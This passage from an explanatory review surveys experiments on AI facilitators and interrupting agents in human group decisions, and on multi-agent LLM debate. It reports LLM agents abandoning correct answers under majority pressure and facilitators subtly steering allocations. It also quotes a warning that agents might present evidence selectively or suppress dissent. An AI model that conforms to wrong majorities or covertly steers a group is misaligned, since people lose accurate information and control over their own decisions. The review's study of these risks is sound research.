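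The third column helps explain why the extra information had so little effect. Without help, 60 per cent of groups mentioned enough facts to put Eldoron ahead, and with the LLM this rose only to 63 per cent. Most of the additional facts therefore didn't change which city the evidence favoured. The larger loss came when groups made their choice, as far fewer chose Eldoron than had the facts to justify it.

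Groups gave more weight to what they heard about Myloria than to what they heard about Eldoron. Each extra point in Eldoron's favour multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each extra point in Myloria's favour cut those odds by about half. If groups had weighed the cities equally, one extra point for each would have left the odds unchanged. One likely reason for the difference is that everyone had arrived preferring Myloria and judged the new facts in that light, as people did in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment. But the analysis can't show which caused which, because members who already favoured Myloria may also have mentioned more good things about it.

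Alsobay and colleagues also suggest that collecting facts may have used up time that groups needed for weighing them. All groups had the same ten minutes, and the LLM's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for a human facilitator's. Participants rated the LLM as better at drawing out and summarising information but also more distracting. The scoring system is another possible source of error. Eldoron is clearly best only if every fact matters equally, and someone who cares more about transport than the weather could reasonably disagree. This would lower the success rate in all four conditions, but it doesn't explain why facilitation failed to raise it.

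The researchers also did not instruct the LLM to recommend a city, because they wanted the group to make its own decision. In another hidden profile experiment, an AI did make a recommendation.

### An AI member with all the facts or only some

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) adapted the task of choosing an airline pilot for teams that talked face to face. They assigned 215 students to 81 teams. Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, built on GPT-3.5, which knew all 40 facts about the four candidates. In the rest, Alex replaced one of the three people and knew only that person's share of the facts. The teams with Alex knew that it had relevant information but not how much.

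Teams with the fully informed Alex chose the best candidate more often than teams without AI. Teams with the partly informed Alex did no better than teams of three people (8 of 28 chose correctly, compared with 7 of 25). Yet both kinds of AI team discussed more facts per person than the all-human teams, and those with the partly informed Alex discussed the most. As in the city task, more discussion of the facts did not by itself lead to better decisions.

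Alex's recommendation seems to have mattered more. The fully informed version recommended the best candidate, so a team could succeed by taking its advice. The partly informed version recommended a wrong one because its share of the facts was misleading in the same way as everyone else's. But its facts were true, and they included some that no other member had. The best response was to use these facts and reject the recommendation, which is hard to do when the team doesn't know the limits of Alex's knowledge.

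Zercher and colleagues found that teams with the partly informed version of Alex, the AI, trusted it less and questioned its answers more. This caution protected some teams from bad advice, but it may also have led them to discount useful facts. People can confirm what a colleague says if they also know it, but nobody could confirm the facts that only Alex had. Teams therefore had the most reason to doubt those facts, even though they were the ones they most needed from the AI.

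Among the teams without a fully informed AI, nearly all that decided correctly had at least one member who favoured the best candidate before the discussion. This was true of six of the seven successful human teams and all eight successful teams with the partly informed Alex. With the fully informed Alex, success no longer depended on members' initial preferences, so the AI could take the place of a member who favoured the best candidate from the start.

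The comparison is imperfect because the partly informed Alex worked with two people and the fully informed Alex worked with three. Teams also rarely have an assistant that already has all their members' information. Members would have to give it their separate notes before the meeting, and some might leave out the same awkward facts they would leave out of a conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI can solve that problem.

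### Why agreement is a poor measure of success

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged facilitators mainly by whether groups came to agree. They ran two studies with 879 people, who decided how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time for five minutes, and then each member proposed a division. The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. Gemini either summarised the discussion or asked questions when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

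Facilitation didn't significantly increase consensus in the second study, the only one with unfacilitated groups for comparison. Consensus had little room to rise, because the median score after the first discussion was already 91. On the researchers' scale, 100 means all three members proposed the same division and 25 means they agreed no more than they would by chance. Groups also had an incentive to agree, since greater agreement gave them more say in where the money went.

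Even a large increase in consensus would have been little evidence that facilitation corrects errors, because the score depends only on how similar the members' answers are. The clinic team would have scored 100 for agreeing on 2,016 injections. If the trainee had then objected, the score would have fallen even though the team had moved closer to the truth. The charity task had no correct answer, so its results couldn't show whether a group's members had resolved a disagreement well or simply given in.

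The facilitator that looked for problems most often intervened because members had given no reasons or had agreed too early. It recorded this reason 636 times in 225 discussions. But Parisi and colleagues didn't test whether its questions led people to notice anything they had overlooked.

Participants still preferred facilitation to unassisted discussion, and many said that it made sure everyone was heard. But the transcripts show that messages were about as unevenly distributed within facilitated groups as within the others, and people wrote slightly less when an AI was present (14 messages per discussion instead of 15). A summary that names everyone might help people feel included without changing who talks. Message counts are also an imperfect measure of influence, so they could have missed some real improvement.

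Facilitation also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one than they did without AI. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of charities and facilitators. The transcripts suggest that the AI repeated ways of splitting the money that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and so made them seem more established. The shift shows that a facilitator can influence a decision without recommending anything, and that a measure of consensus can miss this influence. It wasn't an error, because no allocation was objectively right.

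AI systems can also influence agreement as ordinary members of a group. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 in which 0 to 18 members were AI agents and the rest were people recruited from universities in China. Over 40 rounds, members met in random pairs and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They earned more when their descriptions matched. Participants knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

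Agreement was lowest in the groups with a middling share of agents, which ran on the Qwen2.5-VL model. The final similarity between descriptions was 0.70 in the all-human group, 0.75 with three agents, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with twelve and 0.73 with eighteen. Of the two groups that agreed most, the one with three agents described something recognisable, such as a sitting rabbit, while the one with eighteen listed triangles and squares. People were less satisfied with the final description in the group with the most agents.

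Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their similarity. The agents all ran on the same LLM, so they began with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. Someone who met several agents in a row would hear much the same thing each time and could mistake it for the group's opinion. People were reluctant at first to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, but not in the group with eighteen agents, where the reluctance disappeared. A real team that adds several assistants built on one LLM could likewise mistake their shared habits for independent agreement.

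The exact proportions deserve little confidence because, judging by the numbers of participants, the researchers tested only one group for each proportion. Chance events early on could have pushed a group towards or away from agreement, and analysing its members separately doesn't remove that problem. When the researchers replaced the eight agents with ones using a smaller model, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73, which could be due to either the model or the particular group. The researchers suggest that a moderate share of agents might help prevent groupthink. But a group can fail to settle on a description without finding a fault in any, and members had nothing to gain from disagreeing in this game.

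### How the experiments compare

| Study | Model | Power differences | Stakes | Dissent voiced | Information shared | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | None | 40 cents per correct decision | AI supplied objections | No direct measure | Small gain from one of four critics |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Three seniors, one junior | Junior's apparent bonus | Juniors typed more with private channel, but weak evidence | No direct measure | No correct answer |
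| Alsobay and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | Flat fee | No direct measure | 2.9 more facts | No significant change |
| Zercher and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | None | Bonus for correct choice | No direct measure | More facts discussed | Better only with fully informed AI |
| Parisi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 mini | None | $7,200 for charity | No direct measure | No direct measure | No correct answer |
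| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | None | Pay for matching partners | No direct measure | No direct measure | No correct answer |

Only one experiment had a hierarchy, and its task, unlike those in three others, had no correct answer. None of the experiments therefore tested the situation in the clinic, where a junior member knows that the leader has made a mistake. An AI counterargument might make it easier for the junior member to speak up, but the leader would still have to accept the correction.

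Paying for accuracy and allowing more time don't seem to be enough to make groups use their information well in hidden-profile tasks. The students choosing a pilot could earn a bonus and had up to 30 minutes to talk, while the people choosing a city received a flat fee and had ten minutes. Without AI, 28 per cent of the pilot groups and 31 per cent of the city groups found the best option, though the tasks differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

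All of these models are at least a generation old. A current LLM would probably repeat itself less than the GPT-3.5 critic did and keep a more accurate tally of the facts. That might not help much if the group still decides how to weigh the facts, since many of the groups choosing a city already had enough facts to find the right one. An LLM that added up the points and recommended Eldoron would probably have changed more decisions. But it would be an adviser rather than a facilitator, and the group would again need a way to notice when the LLM's advice was wrong.

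## When an AI should interrupt a discussion

Many of the AI critics and facilitators in these experiments spoke on a schedule, whether or not anything had gone wrong. An assistant that speaks only when the group needs it has to decide at every turn whether to speak. Staying silent may let an error survive, but a false alarm wastes time and makes the next warning less credible.

### How many interruptions are justified

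Suppose 5 per cent of the turns in a discussion contain an error, and an AI agent catches 80 per cent of these errors but also interrupts on 10 per cent of the turns that contain none. In 1,000 turns it catches 40 of the 50 errors and raises 95 false alarms, so only about 30 per cent of its interruptions are justified. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent raises that share to about 81 per cent, even though the agent catches no more errors.

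| Turns with an error | False-alarm rate | Errors caught in 1,000 turns | False alarms | Justified interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |

The same agent looks much worse in a group that rarely makes mistakes, because it has more chances to raise a false alarm and fewer real mistakes to catch.

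Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms do. Let M be the harm from a missed error and F the harm from a false alarm. If the group always corrects an error once the agent points it out, the agent should speak whenever the probability of an error is above F/(F + M). When a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, that threshold is 10 per cent. The agent in the first row is then worth having, since catching errors prevents 360 units of harm and its false alarms cause 95. In the vaccination clinic, a missed error could do far more harm than nine false alarms.

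The formula treats each turn as the last chance to speak, but an agent can wait a turn or two to see whether someone else notices the error. The formula also assumes that people keep listening.

### What happens to frequent warnings

People can start to dismiss interruptions when too few of them matter, as hospital prescribing software shows. The software alerts clinicians to matters such as drug interactions, and clinicians can override the alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49 to 96 per cent across different health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. At one large medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later assessment classed 92 per cent of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the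 number of alerts by 75 per cent and made clinicians more willing to accept them.

If a team ignored 87 per cent of an agent's interruptions, whether or not they were right, the agent in the first row would correct about five errors instead of 40. Those corrections would save the team 47 units, but it would still lose 95 to false alarms, so it would be better off without the agent.

Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading alerts carefully at first and later dismissing them by habit. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much to process, or they may become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. An AI agent that repeats the same objection in every meeting could desensitise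 people to it, even if the agent seldom speaks.

The evidence that alert volume itself causes harm is weaker than the override rates suggest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the study was cross-sectional and relied partly on nurses' own reports, and busier wards may both produce more alerts and tire nurses more. An override can also be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate or the patient a known exception, and recommends tracking the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

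### Prompting people to look again

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the agent says. A mistaken correction can mislead a group, whereas an unnecessary question mostly takes up time. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM to make friction interventions, which are remarks that slow a discussion so that members re-examine a belief.

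The model first looks for a "frictive state", in which one person believes a claim that matters to the task and another sees evidence against it. It describes the disagreement in ordinary language, then writes a remark that directs people back to the evidence without necessarily saying who is right. If one planner said the clinic could give 2,016 injections and another said 1,008, the model might prompt both to explain how many hours they had counted.

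Real conversations contain few such interventions to learn from, so GPT-4o generated most of the training material. It described the disagreements in excerpts of dialogue from two group puzzles, wrote possible interventions and scored them. Nath and colleagues paired better interventions with worse ones and swapped in equivalent playing cards to create more examples, producing 68,618 for the larger set of conversations. They report that human annotators, who checked 50 pairs from each puzzle, made choices consistent with GPT-4o's rankings.

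The mathematics describes a game between two players. One describes disagreements, and the other writes remarks that people should prefer to leaving the disagreement as it is. The first player looks for disagreements that are hard to improve on, which forces the second to write better remarks. Penalties keep both close to a reference model. Nath and colleagues showed that a single model can learn both roles by minimising

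(1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

Here ΔR is how far training has shifted the model towards the better remark in a pair, given the conversation and the description of the disagreement. ΔR′ is the same shift given the conversation alone. If training doubles the probability of the better remark and halves that of the worse one, the shift is ln 2 − ln ½, or about 1.39. The loss is smallest when the two shifts add up to 1/β, so β sets how strong a preference the model should learn.

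GPT-4o then judged the results. On conversations from one puzzle, it preferred the trained model's remarks to the reference model's 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for a model trained with the best standard method. The evidence is modest because GPT-4o had also written the training examples and no group of people received the remarks. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration, and suggest limiting how often the agent may speak or letting it intervene only when the task is at risk.

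A follow-up paper, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), tested the agent in 50 simulated groups working on a card puzzle, with copies of GPT-4o-mini playing the members. Each card shows a letter or a number, and the group must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Groups with the friction agent found the right answer 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for groups with the next best agent.

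When the researchers told the members to acknowledge the agent's remarks but not act on them, accuracy with the friction agent rose to 52.6 per cent. The researchers interpret this as robustness, because later remarks can make up for earlier ones the group disregarded. But if groups do at least as well when told to disregard the remarks, the remarks' contribution is unclear. All the rival agents intervened too, so the comparison doesn't show how the groups would have done without interruptions.

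The method can also miss false agreement, because it starts from contradictory beliefs, and an agent reading a transcript can find these only if people express them. The clinic's trainee kept his doubt to himself, so the conversation contained no disagreement to detect. An agent could still have caught the error by redoing the sum.

### Accepting good interruptions and resisting bad ones

An interruption can also be wrong, in which case the group should ignore it. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, trained LLMs to receive interventions more critically. In one of their examples, a group sees cards showing U, S, 8 and 9 and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The group should turn over U and 9, because an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule.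 Someone suggests turning over the 8 as well, which sounds sensible but can't test the rule, since the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind the 8.

The training rewards the model for progress on the task. It also penalises any difference between the model's response and the response it would give if the prompt added that the suggestion "will definitely not improve your performance". This discourages the model from adopting an idea just because someone proposed it. On its own, the penalty would teach the model to ignore all suggestions. A medium penalty worked better than a very weak or a strong one.

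The trained model scored 0.88 out of 1 on the card puzzle, compared with 0.82 for the best alternative. In a second puzzle, about the weights of coloured blocks, it scored 14.06 against 9.56 on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of conclusions the group shared. LLMs played every part, and GPT-4o made all the interventions. The scores also don't measure how often the model accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, so they are only indirect evidence of appropriate reliance.

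### Interrupting to save time

AI agents may also interrupt each other to save computation rather than to correct errors. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), a listening agent receives a message in small chunks and can stop the speaker once it has enough information. The tasks were a word-guessing game, scheduling meetings and judging a debate, and all the participants were LLMs.

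LLMs that were only told to interrupt when ready did so too early. In the scheduling task, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6 per cent of the time, although a typical message had nearly four chunks. They missed information and had to ask for it, so conversations grew from 11.5 messages to 15. In the guessing game, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong.

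The researchers then simulated how conversations would continue from different stopping points, and trained a model called HandRaiser on the points that saved text without lowering success. The model cut text by 32.2 per cent compared with uninterrupted conversation and achieved similar or better results.

HandRaiser still failed in four ways. It sometimes interrupted too early, between chunks that split a meeting slot's start time from its end time, or only to ask the speaker to continue. Occasionally it waited so long that it saved almost nothing. In one early interruption, the listener cut in when the speaker said the previous answer was incorrect, and so missed the clue that would have corrected that answer. A system that rewards brevity could cut off objections in the same way, particularly when the listener is confident it already understands.

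### Recognising when a group is stuck

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could tell when a group needed help. The system looks for eight kinds of breakdown, including conflicting goals, forgotten constraints and commitments made before the group has examined the risks. It stays silent unless it finds one that warrants intervention, in which case it selects instructions for that problem and writes a short message to the group.

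The test contained 3,244 points in conversations, half of which called for an intervention. Most came from real discussions on the software site GitHub and from meeting transcripts, and 800 came from synthetic conversations. The baseline was an LLM that simply wrote the next reply. ProACT's choices were more appropriate than the baseline's with each of five LLMs, according to a separate LLM judge. The largest gain was with Kimi K2.5, from 22 to 87 per cent.

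The baseline was easy to beat on timing because, with GPT-5.4, it replied at every point labelled for silence. ProACT replied at 39 per cent of those points, and its reported figures imply that it spoke at about 72 per cent of the points labelled for intervention. If only 5 per cent of turns needed an intervention, about 9 per cent of ProACT's messages would come at the right points according to the labels. The judge rated ProACT's behaviour inappropriate at only about 10 per cent of the points labelled for silence. The right moment to speak is partly a matter of opinion, and neither the labels nor the judge's scores came from the people in the conversations. Those people never saw ProACT's messages either, so the test can't show whether it would have helped them.

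### Correcting a fact and contesting a judgement

A narrower task makes false alarms easier to identify. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech agent that receives a document before joining a meeting. It speaks when the group misstates something in the document or lacks a fact from it. At each turn, an LLM compares the discussion with the document and records any problem. A separate check looks for signs that the group has already solved it. The agent normally speaks only after detecting the same problem on two turns, and it must be able to cite a sentence from the document.

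Oh and colleagues first tested Jarvis on 180 simulated discussions of research papers, with 4,320 planted events. It responded to 91 per cent of the unanswered questions that the paper could settle and 77 per cent of the false claims that nobody corrected. When the speakers solved the problem themselves, it stayed silent 97 per cent of the time. Without the waiting period and the check for corrections, in 80 per cent of such cases it spoke before the speakers could correct themselves.

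An AI that waits to interrupt can let errors pass. Jarvis missed 166 of the 720 uncorrected false claims, 44 of them because it waited to see whether the problem would persist and never returned to it. Claims borrowed from a different paper accounted for 117 of the misses. Jarvis could easily compare a wrong number with the right one, but had more trouble noticing that a claim appeared nowhere in the document.

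Jarvis then joined 14 video meetings with a total of 23 people. A researcher led each meeting and planted false statements. Jarvis acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors, and participants corrected another ten before it did. It also acted on 19 of 32 unplanned errors. Of the 164 interventions it prepared, 148 were fully correct, 15 were partly correct and one was wrong. The participants knew that some statements would be false, which may have made them more alert than people in an ordinary meeting. The study did not measure whether the groups made better decisions.

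The approach also depends on the document being right. If the clinic's team had given Jarvis the leader's draft, it would have treated 2,016 as correct. If the trainee had then said 1,008, Jarvis might have corrected him in front of everyone and cited the page.

A document can rarely settle a dispute about judgement. An agent can cite the rota if someone says the clinic has six nurses and the rota lists five, but if the team disagrees about whether to open on a Sunday, an agent that declares one side wrong is taking part in the decision. Asking each side for its reasons gives the agent less influence, but still some, as the facilitators that shifted money between charities showed. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent that chooses when to speak could also present evidence selectively or suppress dissent. Such steering is harder to detect than a false correction because there is no answer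 to check it against.

### When people want to hear from an agent

The best evidence on when people want an AI to interrupt comes from people judging their own conversations. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to chat in small groups about research or plans such as a trip. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 messages containing facts that could have helped. Group members then marked the best point in the chat for each message and the range of points they would have accepted. They agreed unanimously on the best point for only 30 per cent of the messages, but everyone accepted at least one common point for 77 per cent.

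Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 LLMs in 28 configurations. In the live version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and had to decide without knowing what came next.

| Who placed the message | At a point someone considered best | At a point someone accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| LLMs, after reading the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
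| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Nearly half of the live LLM placements came before anyone would have accepted them, much like the premature interruptions in the scheduling task. In explaining why they were speaking, the models cited the message's relevance 93 per cent of the time and almost never weighed the benefit of waiting. People also found the live task hard, and their small lead over the average LLM is based on only 192 placements. The best LLM configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8 per cent.

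Interrupting when people prefer may not be the best way for an AI to prevent errors. The messages in Wang and colleagues' study offered useful facts but weren't chosen to correct mistakes, and participants judged them in hindsight. Nobody received a message during the conversation, so Wang and colleagues couldn't test whether one sent at the preferred moment would have changed what the group did.

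The meetings with Jarvis show how the two can conflict. In some parts, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred that it speak directly, and eight said it depended. Participants also rated hand-raising as less intrusive, although they always tried it second, which may have affected the ratings. But Jarvis waited more than 50 seconds for permission on one request in ten, and nine corrections expired because nobody called on it within a minute.

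Waiting for a natural pause can also give a group time to build on a mistake. The hidden profile experiments suggest that a correction may do more good before members have chosen a side. An agent could raise its hand for minor points and speak up at once when the group is about to act on an error. In the clinic, even an awkwardly timed correction would have been useful before the hospital sent the invitations, but it would have helped little after that.

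## Experiments on groups made up of AI models

In the experiments described so far, at least one person took part in the decision or judged the result. Developers also build groups made up entirely of LLMs, which check one another's work before a person sees it. An LLM will often drop a correct answer when others disagree, even though it has no career to protect or colleagues to offend.

### How multi-agent debate works

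In multi-agent debate, several agents, which may be copies of one LLM, first answer a question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and can revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents vote on the final answer or another LLM decides it.

Developers had two reasons to expect this to catch errors. An LLM's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the other copies may not repeat one copy's mistake, and a vote can overrule it. Exchanging reasons should also help when most of the group is wrong. Suppose three agents check the plan for the vaccination clinic. Two accept the figure of 2,016, while the third multiplies six nurses by 12 injections by 14 hours and gets 1,008. A simple vote would approve the wrong total. In a debate, the third agent can show its working for the other two to check, although it may give way to them instead.

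### Debate compared with working alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether reading other agents' reasoning helped groups of ten copies of the same LLM. Each group worked for three rounds and then voted. The researchers compared debate, in which agents read each other's reasoning, with two alternatives. In isolated self-correction, each agent received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the other, each agent saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

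One test used math word problems with unusually large numbers, and the other used multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
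| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Multiple choice, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate beat a single answer in four of the six comparisons but never beat self-correction, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant for Llama. Qwen did better on maths after reading about unrelated problems than after reading solutions to the problem at hand. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic methods. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as much text as self-correction, mainly because each agent had to read nine others.

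Debate among AI agents can fail when an agent adopts the most common answer from the previous round, when an agent drops a correct answer after reading the others' answers, or when the vote rejects a correct answer that at least one agent gave.

| Test and model | Adopted the most common answer | Dropped a correct answer | Correct answer lost the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
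| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 26.5% | 70.0% | 32.3% |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4% | 10.9% | 9.3% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| Multiple choice, Ministral-3-8B | 80.5% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 21.4% | 24.3% |

The first column includes agents that followed a correct majority, so a high figure there isn't necessarily a fault. In the maths test, Qwen agents corrected 18.8 per cent of their wrong answers but dropped only 6.9 per cent of their right ones. The 70 per cent figure comes from one model on one test, and the same model dropped far fewer correct answers on the other test.

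The last column also needs careful reading, because if ten agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would pick the right answer 94 per cent of the time. A correct answer among the ten therefore doesn't show that any agent knew it. Lucky guesses are rare in the maths test, so Ministral's 32.3 per cent is better evidence that the group had a sound answer and lost it.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, correct answers lost the vote most often where agents followed the majority least. This doesn't support their claim that following the majority is the strongest predictor of such losses. Qwen agents corrected errors at a higher rate than they introduced them, yet the group still did worse than with self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote for this too, but on the multiple-choice test there is a simpler explanation. If 60 agents in 100 are right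 and 12.9 per cent of them drop their answer, the group loses about eight correct answers. If 18.9 per cent of the other 40 correct theirs, it gains about eight, so the group has about as many correct answers after debate as before.

These models are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The agents also saw only a version of each other's reasoning shortened to about 100 words, and might have found more mistakes if they had read the full working. Having each agent read the responses of two other agents instead of nine made little difference. Qwen agents still adopted the most common answer 69.4 per cent of the time in the maths test.

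### Where debate helps

Some debates between larger models also did better than a single answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on 1,000 difficult questions from many subjects. A single Qwen agent was right 66.5 per cent of the time. Two Qwen agents in debate did no better, at 66.6 per cent, but three reached 72.1 per cent. Replacing one of the three with Llama raised this to 73.0 per cent, although Llama was the weaker model on its own, and adding a judge raised it to 74.2 per cent. On easier common-sense questions, one agent already scored 85.5 per cent, and the best group scored only 86.7 per cent.

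Debate therefore seems to help most when questions are hard, there are at least three agents and a judge makes the decision. The benefit of mixing models is less certain, because a gain of 0.9 percentage points on 1,000 questions could be due to chance. All these results use a single answer as the baseline, and most of the groups in *The Cost of Consensus* also beat that baseline. These comparisons don't show how well three agents would have done by voting, or by each revising its work alone.

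Yao and colleagues also looked at cases in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and measured how often the group failed to end with every agent right. The failure rate was 62.7 per cent with two Qwen agents, 31.7 per cent with three, and 27.5 per cent when one of the three was Llama. Disagreement that lasted to the end counted as failure, and two agents have no majority to settle it.

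The researchers wrote eight sets of instructions to vary how agreeable the agents were. These ranged from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and disagrees when it has grounds, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony ahead of accuracy. Among groups without a judge, those made up of peacemakers did worst and mixed groups did best. Some willingness to agree is useful, because an agent that never changes its answer can't learn from one that is right. In groups with a judge, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

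### One correct dissenter

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested whether a single dissenter could protect an LLM from a wrong majority. They chose 400 humanities questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and confidently by itself, then showed it arguments that three other models had written in advance for a wrong answer. The model switched to the wrong answer on 76 per cent of the questions. When one of the three argued for the correct answer instead, it switched on only 5 per cent.

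When the same arguments were presented in two other ways, the model gave way about 98 per cent of the time. The dissenter reduced this to 25 per cent in one case and 44 per cent in the other. Across all three presentations, the reduction was between 54 and 73 percentage points. A dissenter who stated the correct answer without reasons achieved 80 to 90 per cent of the effect. As with Asch's students, breaking the majority's unanimity mattered most.

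In practice, a developer can't ensure that the dissenter is always right. Kumarappan and Mujoo's results suggest that a mistaken dissenter may do little harm when the model knows the answer. Llama rarely adopted the wrong answer when one agent in four argued for it and the other three argued for the right one. But Kumarappan and Mujoo selected questions on which the model was already confident. A mistaken dissenter could be more persuasive when the model is unsure.

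Instructions to resist pressure worked less reliably. The best one told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said. It cut the rate by 65 points when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to other models, but by only 14 when the prompt asserted the wrong answer without mentioning them. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports more success with a devil's advocate prompt, which reduced conformity and sycophancy.

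The dissenter experiment didn't involve a live debate, and its rates come from a classifier that used each model's internal activity to estimate which answer the model favoured. The rates also varied greatly between models. In the first arrangement, where all three arguments favoured the wrong answer, Mistral-7B gave way on 87 per cent of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 8 per cent.

A dissenter can even increase conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), an LLM answered after six other agents. Conformity in Llama3-70B fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the majority shrank from six agents to three. But when one of the six disagreed with the others, conformity in Qwen2-72B rose from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent in one of the test's settings. A developer who plans to add a dissenter should therefore test its effect on the model in question.

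LLMs also conform when they judge pictures. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested 12 open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on simple tasks such as matching lines or colours. It used only pictures that a model judged correctly when alone. When told that other participants had all chosen the wrong option, some models chose it nearly every time. Conformity fell sharply if a fifth of the other answers were right, and almost disappeared if half were. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer. The models have no reputation to lose, so they may have learned this pattern from human writing, but the experiment can't establish the cause.

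### Following the majority when there is no right answer

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, August 2026) reports on a study from *Science Advances*. An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the experiment in detail. Agents chose between two options, with no reason to prefer either. They started with random choices, and then one agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and chose again.

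The probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, and β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 60 of 100 agents choose the first option, m is 0.2. With β at 1, the next agent chooses that option 60 per cent of the time, which matches the existing split. With β at 3, it does so 77 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

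In most of the models, β fell as groups became larger. Groups of up to about 30 agents could reliably agree when running on Llama 3 70B, compared with about 80 on GPT-4o and about 1,000 on GPT-4 Turbo. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares the largest figure with the 150 to 200 people who can maintain a group without formal rules. But following the majority is a sensible way to settle an arbitrary choice, such as which of two equally good file formats to use, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agents would also agree on a mistake.

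The warnings about wrong answers and unsafe values in Dolan's article come from two follow-up papers. One is the experiment with pictures. The other, by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, covers nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. It adds a term h to the formula for the model's own leaning:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

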